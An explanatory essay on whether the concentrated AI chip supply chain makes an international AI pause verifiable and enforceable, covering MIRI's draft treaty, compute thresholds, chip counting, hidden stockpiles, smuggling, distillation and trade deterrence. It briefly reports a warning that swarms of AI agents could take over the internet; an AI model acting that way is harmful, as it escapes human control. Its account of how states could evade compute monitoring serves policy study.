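# Does supply chain interdependence make an international AI development pause more or less stable?

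## What an AI pause is and how the chip supply chain ties states together

An international AI pause is an agreement between states to stop developing more capable frontier AI, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given date, so a frontier model becomes an ordinary one within a year or two. American and Chinese companies build most of these models, so a pause would have little effect unless both governments joined. It would also need help from several smaller powers, because neither country can make the necessary chips alone.

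Chips matter to a pause because outsiders can count them. Compute is the usual word for the chips, data centres and power that train and run AI. Engineers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Tens of thousands of chips are much harder to carry across a border than an algorithm, which fits on a memory stick. Only a handful of companies know how to make these chips, and they are based in different countries and buy from one another. This shared dependence might help a pause hold or give some state a reason to break out of it.

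### What a pause would look like

*AI 2040* gives a detailed example called Plan A. The report comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, AI becomes the central issue of the 2028 US election, and in 2029 the United States and China reach an agreement. They share research data so that each can check the other's safeguards, and from 2030 to 2035 they hold AI at the level of top human experts. A formal pause follows in 2035, which gives researchers time to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Development restarts in 2040 and continues to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, ten years before the restart.

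Semafor described the plan as a temporary pause of frontier research, and Kokotajlo told its reporter, "We're not exactly de-growthers." Only the years from 2035 to 2040 are strictly a pause. Before then, AI would advance slowly under a limit. Both periods pose much the same practical problem, since each government has to know that the other is respecting the limit. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* stresses that research on aligning and controlling AI would continue, and it contrasts the plan with a complete and permanent pause, which the scenario's writers call Plan S. Other proposals tie the restart to a condition rather than a date. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would last until developers can build superintelligence safely.

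### What "stable" can mean

People who call a pause stable may mean any of three things, and a supply chain could help with one while harming another.

Calling a pause stable may mean that each party prefers staying in it to leaving openly. That preference depends on what each party expects to happen outside the agreement and on its position in the AI race. The leader is the state with the most capable AI, and the follower is the state in second place. A pause preserves the leader's advantage in models, which the follower may resent. But it also gives the follower time to build up its chip industry, so the leader may come to regret agreeing to it.

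People who call a pause stable may mean that nobody gains by cheating. A breakout is a return to AI development, secret or open, by one party while the others still pause. How tempting a breakout is depends on the response window, which is the time a compliant state has to notice the breakout and respond before it loses its position. If a secret project needs twelve months to gain an irreversible lead and inspectors find it after eight, the other states have four months to act. If inspectors need thirteen months, they will find the project too late to stop it, so the pause depends on trust.

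Or they may mean that the agreement can survive a false alarm. Analysts in one country might see an unexplained jump in electricity use in another. If their government has a year to respond, it can ask questions and send inspectors, but if it has only a few weeks, waiting is dangerous and it may restart its own programme on suspicion. The other country then sees a real breakout and responds to it. The pause can collapse this way even if both states wanted it and neither cheated.

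An AI pause could be a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, depending on what the parties want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by developing AI whatever the other does, even though both prefer a joint halt to a joint race, so only a penalty or the loss of some benefit can hold them to the halt. In an assurance game, each side would rather halt if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other won't. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A in terms of assurance, with both countries getting the time they need without having to worry that the other is racing ahead. It is unclear which game the United States and China are in, and their preferences may differ.

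### The chain, stage by stage

The market shares below are from 2024 and 2025 unless another date is given. The estimates of how long it would take to replace a supplier are rougher, since most are based on how long earlier efforts took.

**Minerals.** China dominates the start of the chain. It produced about 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2024, according to the US Geological Survey. The International Energy Agency put its share of rare-earth refining at about 91%, and its share of the strong permanent magnets made from rare earths at about 94%. Gallium goes into power electronics and some specialised chips, and the magnets go into precision motors, including those inside chipmaking machines. Beijing could therefore withhold supplies from American, Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese firms, and it already runs a licensing system for several of these materials. The ores are fairly common,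 but other countries lack refineries, which take years to set up. MP Materials resumed mining at Mountain Pass in California in 2018 and began producing separated rare earths there only in 2023. However, chipmakers need small tonnages, so a government that expects a supply disruption can stockpile.

**Lithography.** A lithography machine prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which chipmakers use for the most advanced chips. It also leads the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon in older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government withheld the licence. The Dutch government shares this power, because parts of the machine come from other countries. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source, which gives the US government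 a say, and the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf make the mirrors and lasers. Installed machines still need ASML's engineers and spare parts, so ASML keeps some leverage over its customers after delivery.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is probably the hardest stage of the chip supply chain to replace. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with the technology in 2019. A latecomer has the advantage of knowing that the method works. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. According to the report, people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for producing them. Building a fleet of machines that can run day and night would take longer still.

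**Chip factories.** Taiwan's TSMC took about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2025, according to the research firm TrendForce, and common estimates put its share of the most advanced processors at around 90%. Taiwan could stop TSMC's exports. The United States could in effect do the same, because its foreign direct product rule extends American law to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American tools or software, and TSMC uses both extensively. China has no similar legal power, but it could blockade Taiwan, though it would then lose its own Taiwanese supplies.

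TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. This took four and a half years even though TSMC is the world's most experienced chipmaker and every supplier was willing to sell to it. China's SMIC has no EUV machines, so it makes fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times on DUV machines, which costs more and yields fewer good chips. Cutting China off from TSMC therefore makes its chips worse and scarcer but does not eliminate its supply.

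**Memory.** An AI processor spends much of its time fetching data, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. Counterpoint Research estimated that two South Korean companies, SK Hynix (62%) and Samsung (17%), held nearly four-fifths of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2025. Micron, which held the other 21%, is American but makes most of its memory in Asia. The South Korean government could block sales to any buyer, and American rules from December 2024 already restrict sales to China, including sales of Korean memory that depends on American technology. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3 in 2022. CXMT, the leading Chinese maker of ordinary working memory, was still trying to produce it in 2025, which suggests that CXMT is at least three years behind.

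**Packaging** joins the processor and its memory on a common base. Most leading AI chips go through a TSMC process called CoWoS, mainly in Taiwan, and in 2025 chips from the Arizona factory still had to cross the Pacific for this step. The American company Amkor is building an advanced packaging plant in Arizona and planned to start production in 2028. Building a replacement looks likely to take two or three years, less time than for lithography. Chinese companies already do simpler packaging on a large scale, so outsiders probably have less leverage over China at this stage than at any other in chip production.

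The United States is strongest in the design stage of the chip supply chain. By most estimates, Nvidia earned more than 80% of revenue from AI processors on the open market in 2025. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, sold about three-quarters of the software that engineers use to lay out chips. The first two are American, and Siemens EDA is German-owned but does much of its work in the United States.

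The US government uses this position. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, remained the most advanced one China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened the rules again, with measures covering overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent also said that Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s while they built up their own industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind", though he has an interest in thinking so. The low orders suggest that China does not have to buy whatever Nvidia will sell it. Huawei and others already design AI processors, but they lack enough advanced factory capacity and memory to make them in quantity.

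The dependence is mutual but very unequal. For the things that limit its AI most directly, China relies on the United States and on American allies and partners, namely the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. The United States also relies on Taiwan and South Korea, but it has friendlier relations with them. It depends on China mostly for minerals, and losing that supply would hurt carmakers and arms manufacturers as much as chipmakers. China can therefore put pressure on the whole American economy, while the United States can put narrower pressure on China's access to compute.

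Supply cutoffs differ in how quickly they take effect, as well as in how large their effects are. A factory that loses its service engineers may struggle within months, while one that loses its gallium supply can draw on stocks for a while. A country that can't buy new AI chips can keep using its old ones for years. Cutting off supply therefore slows the growth of a state's compute but leaves its existing data centres running, and a breakout could start in those.

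### Watching and denying

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave a general account of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that economic networks grow lopsided because new users join where most others already are, so a few hubs end up with most of the traffic. Optimists about trade had tended to picture a web in which everybody depends on everybody else, so that nobody can risk being aggressive. In a lopsided network, a state with legal authority over a hub, and officials who know how to use it, gains two abilities.

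A state that controls a network's hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman called this the "panopticon" effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. The state can also shut others out, which they called the "chokepoint" effect. Their leading case was SWIFT, the Belgian service banks use to send each other payment messages. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

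Both effects also apply to chips, though less neatly. Banks send messages through SWIFT all day, so its records are nearly complete and being disconnected does immediate harm. After ASML ships a lithography machine, it learns about the machine's use mainly through servicing. An AI chip may need nothing from its maker after the sale except software updates. Whoever monitors a hub in the chip trade therefore has a good record of what states have bought but a much poorer one of how they use it.

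In a pause, states could use the panopticon effect to gather evidence about compliance and the chokepoint effect to punish violations, but punishment can weaken monitoring. If Washington cuts Chinese firms off from a supplier, it can no longer see what they would have bought there, and it gives them a reason to build up sources that foreigners can't inspect. A state that could deny chips to a cheat could also deny them just as easily to a party that has kept its word, or threaten to do so to win a tariff dispute. A follower that signs a pause therefore has to judge both whether its suppliers have this power and how they would use it.

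### Where diplomacy stands

No AI pause is in force, but the idea of slowing down came up at summits in 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow their work. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left the industry, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed with Amodei. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

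Amodei argued that stricter regulation would require cooperation between the United States and China, but he also warned against letting China become the dominant AI power. Neither government welcomed this at first. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), President Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China in the race, while the Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Each side saw a proposal for mutual restraint as a trick to restrain it alone, and such suspicion makes cooperation hard to achieve in an assurance game.

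China and the United States still held their first dialogue on AI, during a round of trade consultations in the United States, China's commerce ministry said on 24 September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The consultations also covered tariffs. When Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended the next day, the White House announced a standing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

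Within a week Trump had cooled on the idea. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that he had turned down appeals for joint safety work and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies. But his Treasury Secretary, Bessent, said in New York on 10 November that the coming summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list that item. At that date the governments had still not announced a day for the exchange or said who would staff the incident channel. The same article cites Christopher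 LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for alerts, one side could misread a technical accident as an attack, a false-alarm problem that already exists without a pause.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, which was the firmest result of the meeting. The agreement limits how armies use AI but not how capable the models become, and Bessent said that it had "nothing to do with competition".

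It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) carried the summit account of China's state news agency, Xinhua, in which Xi calls for more communication on AI risks and Trump calls for cooperation on "super intelligence", but which mentions no session of the dialogue. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks after the summit doesn't mention one either. The leaders' own conversation could count as the exchange, though neither government seems to have described it that way. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), and the dispute over AI chips remains unresolved.

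## The case that a concentrated supply chain makes a pause verifiable

No agreement that Washington and Beijing reached in 2026 would let either government check whether the other had stopped developing AI. Some researchers think the chip supply chain could provide most of that check. Few factories make AI chips, so inspectors posted there could count new chips and follow them to the data centres that use them. On this view, interdependence helps a pause because no state has a large private source of chips.

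### The terms of MIRI's draft

The most detailed version of the argument is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty limits the amount of computation used to train a model. The researchers would prefer to limit what the model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

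The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. Smaller runs would need no approval. A separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

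Companies could keep running their existing models, so inspectors would need to tell permitted uses of chips from forbidden ones, which requires knowing where the chips are. Under the draft, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to sit in a declared facility. The H100 is a data-centre processor from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of capacity, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days, update it every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would have continuous access to the declared sites, where they could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

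The draft's sixth article would have inspectors track new chips from the plants that make processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), through testing, packaging and assembly, to installation in a declared data centre. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The draft is stricter still about sales of chipmaking equipment. The MIRI researchers consider this feasible because the supply chain is so narrow. When they wrote, most AI chips came from versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants could run. But they note that Chinese suppliers already produce some notable AI chips without TSMC.

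The AI chip supply chain may not stay concentrated. The MIRI researchers list looser supply bottlenecks among the changes that become more likely the longer governments wait, and warn that some developments would rule out robust verification. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and classes the loss of control over new chip production as difficult to reverse. Barnett doubts this will happen soon, since new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. The MIRI draft would still ban research into new ways of making AI chips, partly to keep their production as easy to detect as it is now.

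### Counting from the lithography machine to the data centre

An inspector could count something at every stage, but some counts are much more useful than others. Manufacturers keep their production figures confidential, so the round numbers in the next few paragraphs are only illustrative.

ASML delivers a few dozen EUV lithography machines a year. Each is about the size of a bus and needs regular visits from ASML's engineers, so a count of machines should be nearly exact. However, an inspector could infer little from that count about the number of AI chips. If a machine makes 150 exposures an hour for 7,000 hours a year, and each wafer needs 15 exposures, it can process 70,000 wafers a year. A wafer is a silicon disc 30 centimetres across with room for about 60 processors of the largest size, so one machine could support about four million processors a year, before subtracting defective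 ones. In practice, most of that capacity goes to phones and ordinary computers.

The machine count is useful mainly for showing where an advanced factory could exist. Even for that purpose, it misses plants that use only DUV machines, as SMIC's do, and it would miss any EUV machines that China built for itself, so inspectors would have to watch Chinese factories directly.

A modern chip factory tracks every wafer by computer, and an inspector could check those records against the factory's purchases of blank wafers. Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is a larger source of error. Suppose a factory reports that 36 of the 60 processors on each wafer work when the true figure is 42. Over 100,000 wafers, it could hide 600,000 working processors even if the inspector counted every wafer correctly.

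**Finished chips.** Counting chips after testing and packaging removes most of that error. Every leading AI processor needs HBM, so an inspector could compare TSMC's output with the memory that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron delivered. An H100 uses five memory stacks, so a factory that hid 600,000 such processors would also need three million unrecorded stacks from companies elsewhere. The large memory also makes AI chips easy to tell apart from phone chips. Someone could still write off a working chip as broken and sell it. Under MIRI's draft, a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

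*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a check on declared data centres that needs no new technology. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leaves. Chips could instead report their own locations remotely, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its report. Physical counts at declared sites should be close to exact, but they don't cover sites that a state has not declared.

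These tools are not equally ready. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological hurdle to tracking shipments through manufacturers or spotting new factories. They think factory inspections still need significant work, and they give their lowest grade to checking that new chips contain reliable built-in controls. They also see no technological hurdle to shutting a factory and proving that it is shut. If inspectors could not follow new chips well enough, states could therefore agree to stop making them, and each could confirm fairly easily that the other's advanced factories were idle.

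### How many chips a forbidden run needs

The accuracy inspectors need depends on the limit they are enforcing. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly an H100, does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second if 40% of its capacity goes into useful work. Over a hundred days (8.64 million seconds), it completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A developer would need about 290 such chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, and about 290,000 to reach 10²⁷.

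Published proposals cover this whole range. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, four of which name a limit. MIRI's limit is the lowest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests 10²⁵ FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, two plans for preventing superintelligence, both set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP. The last column of the table is based on an assumed world production of ten million AI chips a year.

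| Ban on runs above | Proposal | Chips for a 100-day run | Share of a year's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's draft | 290 | 0.003% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2,900 | 0.03% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* | 290,000 | 2.9% |

Inspectors would need a count accurate to within about 3% to detect 290,000 missing chips. That looks achievable if they can compare processor counts with memory counts. If the threshold were 290 chips, the count would have to be accurate to within about three chips in 100,000, and a few pallets lost between a packaging plant and an airport would be enough for a violation.

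Factory monitoring can therefore limit very large training runs, but it cannot enforce a low limit by itself. Even a perfect count of new chips would not help much to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because companies, universities and governments already own millions of older chips. The MIRI researchers assume more efficient training than in the example above. On their figures, 100 H100s would pass this limit in 117 days, and 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could stay unregistered, would take two years.

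A ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would be easier to check than one with a lower limit, but it would allow runs that use more than 300 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's, so it might not prevent the development that the pause was meant to stop.

### Chips already sold

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks for inspectors: stopping the misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They expect the concentrated supply chain to keep the monitoring of new chips manageable for years. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

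Their evidence comes partly from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware through public records and satellite images. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. It had identified the buildings that held only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. One owner with a million chips like the one in the example could complete a 10²⁷ run in 29 days. The missing chips are probably scattered among many owners, but nobody can be certain.

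Satellites can find large AI data centers. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs rows of cooling towers, which are unusual for such a small building. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 chips, although this figure comes from a single open-source study and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could deliberately conceal a site with as many as 100,000 chips.

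A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run, and one with 100,000 would need about 290 days. Satellite searches would therefore help enforce the higher limit reasonably well, but they would do almost nothing to enforce MIRI's, which the smaller site would exceed in three days.

Smuggling widens the gap, since smuggled chips have no accurate sales records. The MIRI researchers estimated in late 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Barnett adds that a government expecting a ban might secretly stockpile chips before it begins. Governments may also keep many chips in military data centres that they don't want foreigners to see.

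MIRI proposes gathering existing chips into monitored facilities, starting with the largest clusters. Inspectors would cover sites with more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The remaining clusters would take up to two years. Most of the world's AI chips sit in a few big facilities, so most of the capacity would be monitored early. To find the rest, governments would require owners to report their chips, search sales records, pay people who hand chips over and run sting operations against smugglers.

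The MIRI researchers think states cannot skip this search and wait for new, monitored chips to outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist and not on their share of the total. Factory monitoring would still help with the old stock. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if no new chips can leak out, investigators only have to find the hidden ones once, at the start. AI chips also last only a few years, so a secret stockpile would gradually wear out if its owner could not replenish it. This seems to be the best reply to the objection about existing chips, though it does little for the first few years of a pause.

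Other checks rely on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, including whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A secret data centre needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart think governments should focus on tracking chips instead of looking for covert buildings, because developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites. Several small facilities could then replace one large one without looking suspicious.

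### Inspection and secrets

A search for hidden chips would take inspectors into places that governments prefer to keep closed. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. A state could always prove it was not cheating by letting inspectors in, they say, but states refuse because inspectors would see other things as well.

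In their formal model, one state might arm and another monitors it. For a deal to work, monitoring must detect cheating often enough to deter it, which sets a minimum level of openness. It must also not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking or by building up its own forces, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection works and the two states make no deal. The minimum depends on how much a state could gain by cheating.

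In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a side was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, even if one could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. With good enough monitoring, the slower side would be no worse off than without an agreement, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. In the 1990s, the Iraqi office that hid weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Inspectors could not examine one activity without learning about the other, and Iraq obstructed them even after it had suspended its weapons programmes. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where foreign spies could count them. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Britain opposed the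 inspections this would have required, partly because they would have shown how low its stocks had fallen. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. These three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so this obstacle to arms control is at least common.

Counting chips in third countries should ease the trade-off. An inspector in a Taiwanese packaging plant or a South Korean memory factory can record what goes to China, which improves detection without exposing anything inside China. Verification of the battleship treaties could similarly rely on spies. Coe and Vaynman also expect a milder trade-off where civilian firms own the sites and keep few military secrets there, conditions that fit most chip factories better than missile bases.

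Inspecting the factories could also expose secrets. Chinese inspectors at TSMC would be close to the processes that American export controls are meant to keep from China, and they might see customers' unreleased designs. Taiwan's status is a further difficulty because Beijing claims the island. The MIRI researchers point to a precedent in nuclear safeguards. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement could work for chips if Beijing accepted one.

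Counts made in third countries cover only chips that cross a border, so they miss chips that China makes and uses at home. The more of these China makes, the less an inspector in Taiwan can learn about its supply. The United States and China also have most of their existing data centres on their own soil. Inspection that is strict enough to work may be too intrusive for a government to accept, and this trade-off is most severe for chips hidden on a military base. The MIRI draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. This might make inspection acceptable, but would weaken it where a government would most likely put a secret project.

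Political timing may matter as well as the technology. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, and that states that expect deception then sometimes take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. Future leaders in Washington and Beijing might accept a level of access that both governments would refuse today.

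### Falling compute needs

All of these counts are based on the assumption that a dangerous model takes many chips to train. That number falls every year because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. According to Barnett, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on the estimate.

Suppose a dangerous model would take 290,000 chips today. If the number of chips needed fell 3-fold each year, it would be about 10,700 after three years, which is close to the size at which satellites start to miss data centres, and about 1,200 after five years. If it fell 60-fold each year, it would drop below 10,000 in about ten months. A verification system that looks sound when governments sign the agreement could therefore last several years or fail within one.

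One response is to keep lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise it regularly, using broad tests of ability to see when a new model needs less compute to match an older one. That would keep the limit current, but each reduction would move it further into the range where inspectors can't find the chips.

The other response is to slow the research itself. The MIRI draft would ban work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also ban research into more efficient AI chips and into methods for spreading training over unmonitored sites. Efficiency can jump suddenly by more than the 3-fold average. By one estimate that the MIRI researchers cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold on its own.

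Chip counts help only a little in enforcing such a ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s. No known method could find every cluster that small. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work on a small model fail on a big one. Monitoring would therefore make secret research slower and riskier without preventing it.

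Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research, from whistleblower rewards to auditors inside companies. A few again use the supply chain, since the three firms that sell most chip-design software and the factories that would have to make the chips could watch for designs that the agreement forbids. Most of the other methods depend on the small number of people with the right skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Scher informally guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. This is speculative, and it may not hold if AI systems come to do most of the research, because they are much easier to copy and hide than human experts.

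Distillation is a related way around a compute limit. A developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the FLOP count for the new run leaves out most of the compute that produced its abilities. Under the MIRI draft, a distillation run of less than 10²² FLOP would need no approval, and three chips could do one in a hundred days. Inspectors would see the training code and data for larger runs, so they might notice text that another model had produced. Scher also suggests reviewing training data and restricting chips to approved models.

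These replies work for chips that inspectors can reach. They do not cover someone with a few unregistered chips and a copy of a strong model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) have been published. Distillation mainly spreads abilities that some existing model already has, so it is a smaller problem if the pause begins before anyone has trained a dangerous model. A later pause would also make it harder to contain the dangerous model itself. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few, and that the weights of the leading open models fill about one terabyte. No inspector could be sure that a developer had deleted every copy.

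Even a complete register of chips would not slow down a government that openly broke the treaty. By the MIRI researchers' figures, a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under three hours. Passing the limit would not in itself be dangerous, and a system worth breaking the treaty for would presumably take much longer to build. But the government would already have the hardware, so other countries would have less time to respond than if it first had to obtain chips. The researchers considered closing the chip industry and scrapping existing chips, after which a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose monitoring instead to keep the benefits of existing AI.

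## The case that the threat of a cut-off keeps states in a pause

Inspectors can report that a government has restarted forbidden work in its data centres, but they can't stop it. A pause will hold only if governments expect to lose more than they gain by breaking it. The threat of being cut off from the chip supply chain could create that expectation, because a state that broke a pause might lose chips, machines, minerals or customers that it could not replace for years. Some supporters of this idea think a cut-off would hurt both the United States and China, so both would keep to the pause. Others think China needs foreign technology more and want Washington to use that need as pressure.

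### Trade that both sides would lose

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable. Modern wealth consisted largely of credit and commerce, so an army that seized a foreign city would ruin banks and customers that its own country relied on. Angell claimed that war would be futile even for the winner, though people often remember him as having predicted that it was impossible. His argument holds only if leaders care about economic losses and the prize is worth less than the trade they would forfeit.

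Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished two kinds of exposure in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). A country is sensitive to a disruption if it suffers before it can adjust, and vulnerable if it still suffers after adjusting. A chipmaker with two years of gallium in its warehouse is barely sensitive to a Chinese embargo, but vulnerable if no new refinery can open within those two years. Vulnerability should matter more over a pause of five or ten years.

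Trade gives governments a reason to keep cooperating because they would lose by disrupting it. Drezner, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, finds this same reasoning in Kant, Angell, and Keohane and Nye. If the United States and China both promised to restrict trade with a violator, a Chinese government considering breaking the pause would have to weigh the loss of foreign chips, design software and export markets, and an American government would have to weigh the loss of Chinese minerals and customers.

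The prospect of losing trade deters a breakout only if the breakout would end the trade, the people deciding on it care about losses that fall mostly on exporters and chip companies, and those losses are larger than the gain. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, estimates that a sharp decoupling from China would cost the US economy over $1 trillion in sales in a decade, or about $100 billion a year in an economy that produces around $30 trillion annually. A president who believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate all the others might accept that loss. The prospect of losing trade therefore most deters leaders who see AI as an ordinary industry, and those leaders would probably see little need for a pause.

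The political scientist James Morrow pointed out in 1999 that when a cut-off would hurt both countries, a state thinking of cheating has more to fear from it but can also expect its partner to be more reluctant to impose it. Beijing might guess that Washington would overlook a small violation to protect the US supply of magnets. More trade could therefore make small violations more tempting and large ones less so.

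Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer proposed a different mechanism in *Investing in the Peace* (2001). States sometimes fight because each misjudges how much the other cares about an issue, and verbal threats don't help much because a bluffing government can make them too. A government that gives up profitable business to back a demand shows that it values the issue at least as much as the business it lost. Without business ties to cut, it might have to move troops to show this.

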